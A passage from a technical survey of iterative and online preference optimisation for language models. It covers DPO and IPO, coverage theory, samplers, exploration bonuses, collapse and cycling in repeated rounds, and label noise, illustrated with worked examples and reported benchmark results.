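where n is the number of labels. The matrix I measures how much each direction of change in the parameters alters the model's output, Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The shortfall is therefore large if the comparisons reveal little about directions that matter. A lower bound of the same form shows that no other way of learning from those pairs could do much better in general.

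The best choice of pairs depends on the unknown target, so Han and colleagues calculate it using the starting model. They prove that this is nearly optimal if the starting model is close to the target. For A, B and C, their rule would assign about 11% of the labels to pairs containing C, ten times the share of such pairs among random pairs of different responses.

In simulations, the rule did almost as well as one with access to the target, while choosing responses in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. On Anthropic's dialogues, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half of the available pairs won more often when the rule chose the half than when the researchers chose it arbitrarily. The theory assumes that the model can represent the target exactly, which Han and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true of language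 models. The rule also cannot select C unless C is in the pool, and a pool of 16 responses from the starting model contains C about 1.6% of the time.

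## Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

However well developers choose a dataset, the model moves away from it during training. The alternative is to keep going back to the judge. In iterative preference optimisation, also called batched online preference optimisation, developers repeat a loop:

1. Draw two responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask a judge which one is better.
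3. Update the model on the new comparisons with a loss such as DPO or IPO.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Some versions train only on the newest batch and others on everything collected so far. Many draw several responses and pair the best with the worst.

The choice of π_ref in the loss matters more. If it stays fixed at the original starting model, every round has the same target. If developers replace it with the latest model each time, the effect of the reward compounds, and K perfect rounds at β give the same result as one perfect round at β/K. For A, B and C at β = 1, C's share would be 4.5% after one round, 64.6% after two and 98.3% after three. This helps if C really is excellent, but compounding also favours any response that the judge overrates.

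### How each round improves the next sample

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes during training, whereas most theory treats it as a fixed property of the data. The paper's *coverage improvement principle* holds that updating on a large enough batch moves the model into a region around the target where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, so the next update has a smaller error.

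In this analysis, each response has a vector of features φ(y), and models have the form π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(θ·φ(y)). Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features over responses from π. Comparisons provide information only about differences between responses, so they provide little about directions in feature space along which the sampled responses hardly vary. The coverage constant is the smallest C for which the variance of the target's responses is at most C times that of the sampled responses in every direction.

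For A, B and C at β = 0.5, with one feature per response, the target's variance is about 229 times the starting model's in the direction that separates C from the other two. If the first batch contains C a few times and the update assigns it a reward of only 2 instead of 4, C's share still rises from 0.1% to 3.2%, and the variance ratio falls to about 7. About 63 of the next 1,000 pairs will then compare C with a different response, up from about two in the first 1,000.

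Let r_k be the distance between the model's parameters and the target's after k rounds, and C(r) the worst coverage constant among models within distance r of the target. The central inequality is

r_{k+1}² ≤ constant · C(r_k)/n,

up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of comparisons per round. If n exceeds roughly C(R), where R is the largest distance allowed, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by n. Below that batch size the theorem guarantees nothing.

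To reach an error of ε in the parameters, on-policy DPO needs a total of about

max( R²/ε², C(R) · log(R/ε) )

comparisons, ignoring constants and further logarithms. In the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting model needs about C(R)/ε². With C(R) = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give about 5,000 and 100,000. Both methods would reach the target with unlimited data, so the advantage is in how many labels they need.

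The proof requires Bradley–Terry preferences, a judge whose verdicts follow them, and a target that the model can represent exactly. The target's responses must also vary in every feature direction, and coverage must not change too erratically with distance. The simplified totals further assume that β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. Even then, the constant in the inequality starts at about 2,800 before including any terms for the number of features, so these figures are not suitable for choosing a real batch size.

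The rates suggest that if coverage worsens quickly with distance, developers can collect a large first batch while coverage is poor, then smaller batches, and finally a large batch for precision.

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off and then declined over five passes. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. However, the on-policy runs received new labels each round, so part of their advantage may come from the extra labels.

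The same paper proposes a way to avoid depending on the starting model's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that covers every feature direction well. Two rounds are then enough. If A, B and C had one feature each, the fixed distribution would be uniform, so a third of its draws would be C. But this requires someone who can produce C on demand, which the developers could not do.

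### Which responses to pair

The loop can draw one or both responses from a sampler other than the current model. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study how the choice of sampler affects the speed of gradient descent, assuming exact gradients and one parameter per response.

When DPO's estimate of the gap between two rewards is wrong, the gradient scales the error by the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is 0.25 for equal rewards but only 0.018 for a gap of 4, so DPO corrects errors on wide gaps slowly. Sampling pairs in proportion to one over the slope compensates for this. A and C, whose rewards differ by 4, would then be compared about 14 times as often as two responses of equal quality. All the errors would shrink at nearly the same rate, and a well-chosen step size would remove most of each error at once.

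With uniform sampling, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. With a mixed sampler that estimates the gaps from the model's implicit rewards, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the first bound is about 0.07 and the second is less than one millionth.

In these theorems, uniform sampling means sampling uniformly from all possible responses, so C already appears as often as A. The theorems therefore do not cover rare responses. They also require rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

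For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the current model, π_θ. In some pairs, they draw both responses from it. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π_θ^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other comes from one proportional to π_θ^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2), which lies between the current model and the starting model, π_ref. If training has brought A, B and C to 60%, 20% and 20%, the first distribution produces C 79% of the time and the second produces A 83% of the time. But in the first round π_θ = π_ref, so both distributions equal the starting model and C still appears once in a thousand draws.

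The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts after three rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain comes from moving away from the starting model's responses, and the mixed sampler adds one or two points. The same reward model was used to label the pairs and calculate the win rates, so the difference might be smaller with an independent judge.

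### When the model almost never draws the best response

Coverage can improve only after the first batch has provided some information about the good responses. In the 1,000-option experiment in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, DPO never drew the best option. Each option had its own parameter, so learning about one gave no information about the others.

DPO's failure there is not surprising. An option with a constant probability of one in a million would have about a 73% chance of never appearing in DPO's 320,000 draws, and that chance rises as the model shifts probability to other options.

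The exploration bonus that solved the problem is an extra term that encourages the model to try neglected responses. One of the paper's three versions changes the loss to

L_DPO(θ) + κ · E_{y∼π_ref}[ π_θ(y) ].

The new term, weighted by κ, penalises the model for giving probability to responses that are common under the starting model. A bonus meets the paper's condition for optimism if it favours rarer responses more strongly. This term does so because its derivative with respect to a response's probability is κ · π_ref(y), which makes the penalty per unit of probability 900 times as large for A as for C.

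But training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters, and each parameter's update again has the response's current probability as a factor. If A, B and C have one parameter each, the bonus at first raises B's parameter about 87 times as much as C's. The bonus therefore moves probability from A to the other responses without favouring C in particular, and C benefits properly only once it is sampled and wins a comparison.

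Spreading probability can work with 1,000 options, because 64 draws from an even spread would include any given option about once every 16 rounds. Doing the same with language would produce gibberish. In the language-model runs, the bonus worked best at no more than about 1% of the size of the main loss. The responses remained about as coherent as DPO's, and their measured diversity hardly changed.

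Earlier bonuses were instead designed to choose the reward function that fits the comparisons while making the best achievable value of J as high as possible. But J includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, π_ref. Under the KL penalty, the best achievable J is β log Z, and substituting the implicit reward makes Z equal to 1, so the bonus is constant and has no effect. With some other penalties, the bonus is largest when the model equals π_ref, so it pulls the model back towards responses that are already likely.

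This flaw is more in the theory than in the software. The earlier methods used approximations to make training practical. These changed the formula, and the resulting training terms satisfy the new condition. On UltraFeedback prompts with the KL penalty, the new bonuses raised a Mistral model's win rate from 77.5% to between 79.6% and 80.6%, averaged over five runs. The earlier bonuses also worked well in practice, and the best of them came within about a point of the best new one in a single-run comparison.

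The gains were larger on hard mathematics. The experiment excluded every problem that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, then trained on pairs of correct and wrong answers to the remaining problems. The share of AIME 2025 problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 23.2% with DPO to between 28.2% and 29.5% with a bonus. This is the best evidence from language models that bonuses help with unusual answers. However, a correct answer that the model misses twice is only mildly rare, and a problem provides no training pair until the model has found a correct answer. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds also favours a model with more varied answers.

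### Measuring novelty by past comparisons

A response can be rare under the starting model and yet well understood, because the judge has already compared many like it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore base the bonus on past comparisons. For a pair (y, y′), let ψ = φ(y) − φ(y′), and let V_t be the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over all comparisons so far. The uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

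√( ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ ).

This term is small in directions that the judge has compared many times and large elsewhere. The method, DEPO, adds it to the estimated reward gap before calculating the win probability that the bonus maximises. The features are a language model's hidden states, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers.

The earlier responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). After 100 comparisons of y₁ with y₂, the formula gives only 0.10 for y₃ against y₂, even though the judge has never seen y₃, because the features of y₃ and y₂ differ along the same line as those of y₁ and y₂. A new response with features (1, 1) would get 0.71 against y₂. Like DPO's extrapolation to y₃, these values are sensible only if rewards follow the features.

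The practical version also computes the bonus only on responses the loop has already drawn, to avoid extra sampling. The bonus can change how strongly those responses affect training, but it cannot directly steer the model toward a response that has never been drawn.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the total shortfall in win probability over T rounds. In general, the part due to exploration grows with d√T, where d is the number of features. If the sampled pairs vary by at least γ in every direction, it grows with √(dT/γ) instead, which they describe as an improvement. But they also assume that ψ has length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) cannot be smaller than d√T. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

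After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for DPO without a bonus and 40.1% for the best earlier bonus tested. On programming problems, where the labels came from running the code, it beat DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. If the main benefit were finding rare solutions, one would expect a larger gain on the hard problems.

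### Why sampling without a bonus often works

Most iterative training uses no bonus and still does well. Theorists call it *greedy* because each update maximises the current estimate of J, although the model continues to sample at random.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explains the success of greedy sampling by separating two goals. Recovering the whole target distribution requires the right probability for every response, whereas identifying the best response requires only that the learned reward ranks it first. Earlier work showed that the total shortfall in J under greedy sampling grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang proves that the total reward lost by choosing the wrong top response stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues.

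The main assumption is that, for every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin of reward under every reward function the learner considers, not just the true one. This class of reward functions must contain the true one and must not be too large, and each round must find the exact best fit to all the comparisons so far. With a margin, a reward function that picks the wrong response also predicts the comparisons noticeably worse, so enough data will rule it out.

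The KL penalty provides the exploration by limiting how rare a response can become. If the estimated rewards differ by at most 4 and β = 0.5, no response can become more than e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times rarer than at the start. C's probability could therefore fall to about one in three million, but never to zero.

DPO's failure among the 1,000 options lasted for only 5,000 rounds, so it is compatible with a guarantee that holds eventually. The proof's constants show how long that might take. Suppose a reward function is right about A and B but ranks C slightly below B. Because so few of the starting model's pairs contain C, this mistake raises the average loss by only about 0.0005. The bound would then be useful only after tens of billions of comparisons. A real learner would need far fewer, but the theorem does not specify how many.

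Kang's simulation used six responses that were equally likely at the start, so it did not test rare responses either. Greedy sampling found the best response in nearly every context within 100 rounds.

Kang proves a similar result for offline data, where the expected loss from choosing the wrong top response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons from the starting model. The analysis therefore explains why both fresh and old samples can work without deliberate exploration when the best response is clearly better and the starting model gives it reasonably often. It does not explain why fresh samples outperform old ones.

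### Many rounds can lead to cycles or collapse

A loop in which the model produces its own training data can also become unstable. Chen and colleagues, whose one-shot theorems show how μ affects the IPO solution, also study repeated rounds of IPO. Their loop has two parameters. The *reference refresh* α runs from 0, where π_ref stays fixed, to 1, where π_ref is always the latest model. The *on-policy share* λ is the fraction of sampled responses that come from the latest model, and the rest come from a fixed source.

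Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, each winning with probability ½ + a. The balanced solution gives each response one third. Starting near that point, the loop never settles if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

If each response beats the next 80% of the time (a = 0.3) and all sampling is on-policy, the loop oscillates with a fixed reference when β is below about 0.17. With α = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.40. When the reference always follows the latest model, the loop oscillates at any β. The model shifts towards the response that beats its current most likely response, a third response then becomes the better choice, and the cycle repeats.

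For any preferences, the loop settles on a single solution if

α + (λ/2β) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the table of win probabilities and the norm is the most that P − ½ can stretch a vector. In the same example with a fixed reference, this guarantees stability for β above about 0.26. Developers can therefore stabilise the loop by raising β, keeping the reference closer to the original model, or mixing in responses from a fixed source.

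If preferences are strongly transitive, with strict differences between the responses, one response is clearly best and the model can *collapse* onto it. When the reference always follows the latest model, that response's probability approaches 1. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come arbitrarily close as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that more on-policy sampling makes collapse worse. Their bound only partly supports this, because it also contains a factor of 1 − λ and gives no guarantee when all the responses are on-policy.

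In simulations with preferences built from the HelpSteer dataset, both problems worsened with a faster-moving reference or a smaller β. These simulations ran for 3,000 rounds, whereas the language-model experiments described here stopped after three to five. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval 2 score of REBEL, an algorithm that replaces its reference each round, peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts the reward already learned reached 44.1% and was still improving.

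Collapse can be acceptable, since a developer might be happy for the model to answer C every time. But the theorems assume exact win probabilities for every response, including those the model almost never gives. In a real loop, the model can collapse onto B before anyone has sampled C.

### The cost and reliability of new labels

Each round needs new preference labels. One comparison per UltraFeedback prompt in each of three rounds adds up to about 192,000, more than all the human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The language-model experiments in this section all got their new labels from reward models, or from programs that test code or check mathematical answers, rather than from people.

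If a reward model labels the new comparisons, the loop inherits any errors it makes on rare responses, as RSO does. Test programs are safer where they exist, because they do not become less accurate as the model's answers change.

A reward model can estimate the reward gap between two responses, or the probability that one beats the other, as well as pick a winner. Kim and colleagues show that training on these estimates removes the randomness of individual labels. The part of the error due to limited sampling then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but any error in the reward model remains. This made little difference in their Llama-3 experiment, where on-policy training on win probabilities scored 44.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and on-policy DPO scored 45.4%.

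Zhang's preference distillation method needs fewer resources because it keeps the original responses. It trains the policy on a blend of the recorded labels and the win probabilities from a separate preference model. That model outputs only a single reward, which makes it less able to memorise wrong labels. When Zhang trained on randomly flipped labels, DPO's implicit rewards could memorise them, but the separate model could not.

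Zhang compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogues using a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Each win rate is the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
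| Preference distillation | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With accurate labels, distillation closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang calls the performance of distillation and iterative DPO comparable. That is fair for the win rate against the starting model (82.7% for distillation, 84.3% for iterative DPO), but less so for the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses (53.2% and 61.1%).

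When many labels are wrong, the methods rank differently. Iterative DPO uses the preference model to choose the best and worst of several new responses, then treats each choice as certain. At 45% label noise, its win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. Distillation is less vulnerable to wrong labels because uncertain comparisons get win probabilities near one half, which produce only small updates, but it adds no new responses.
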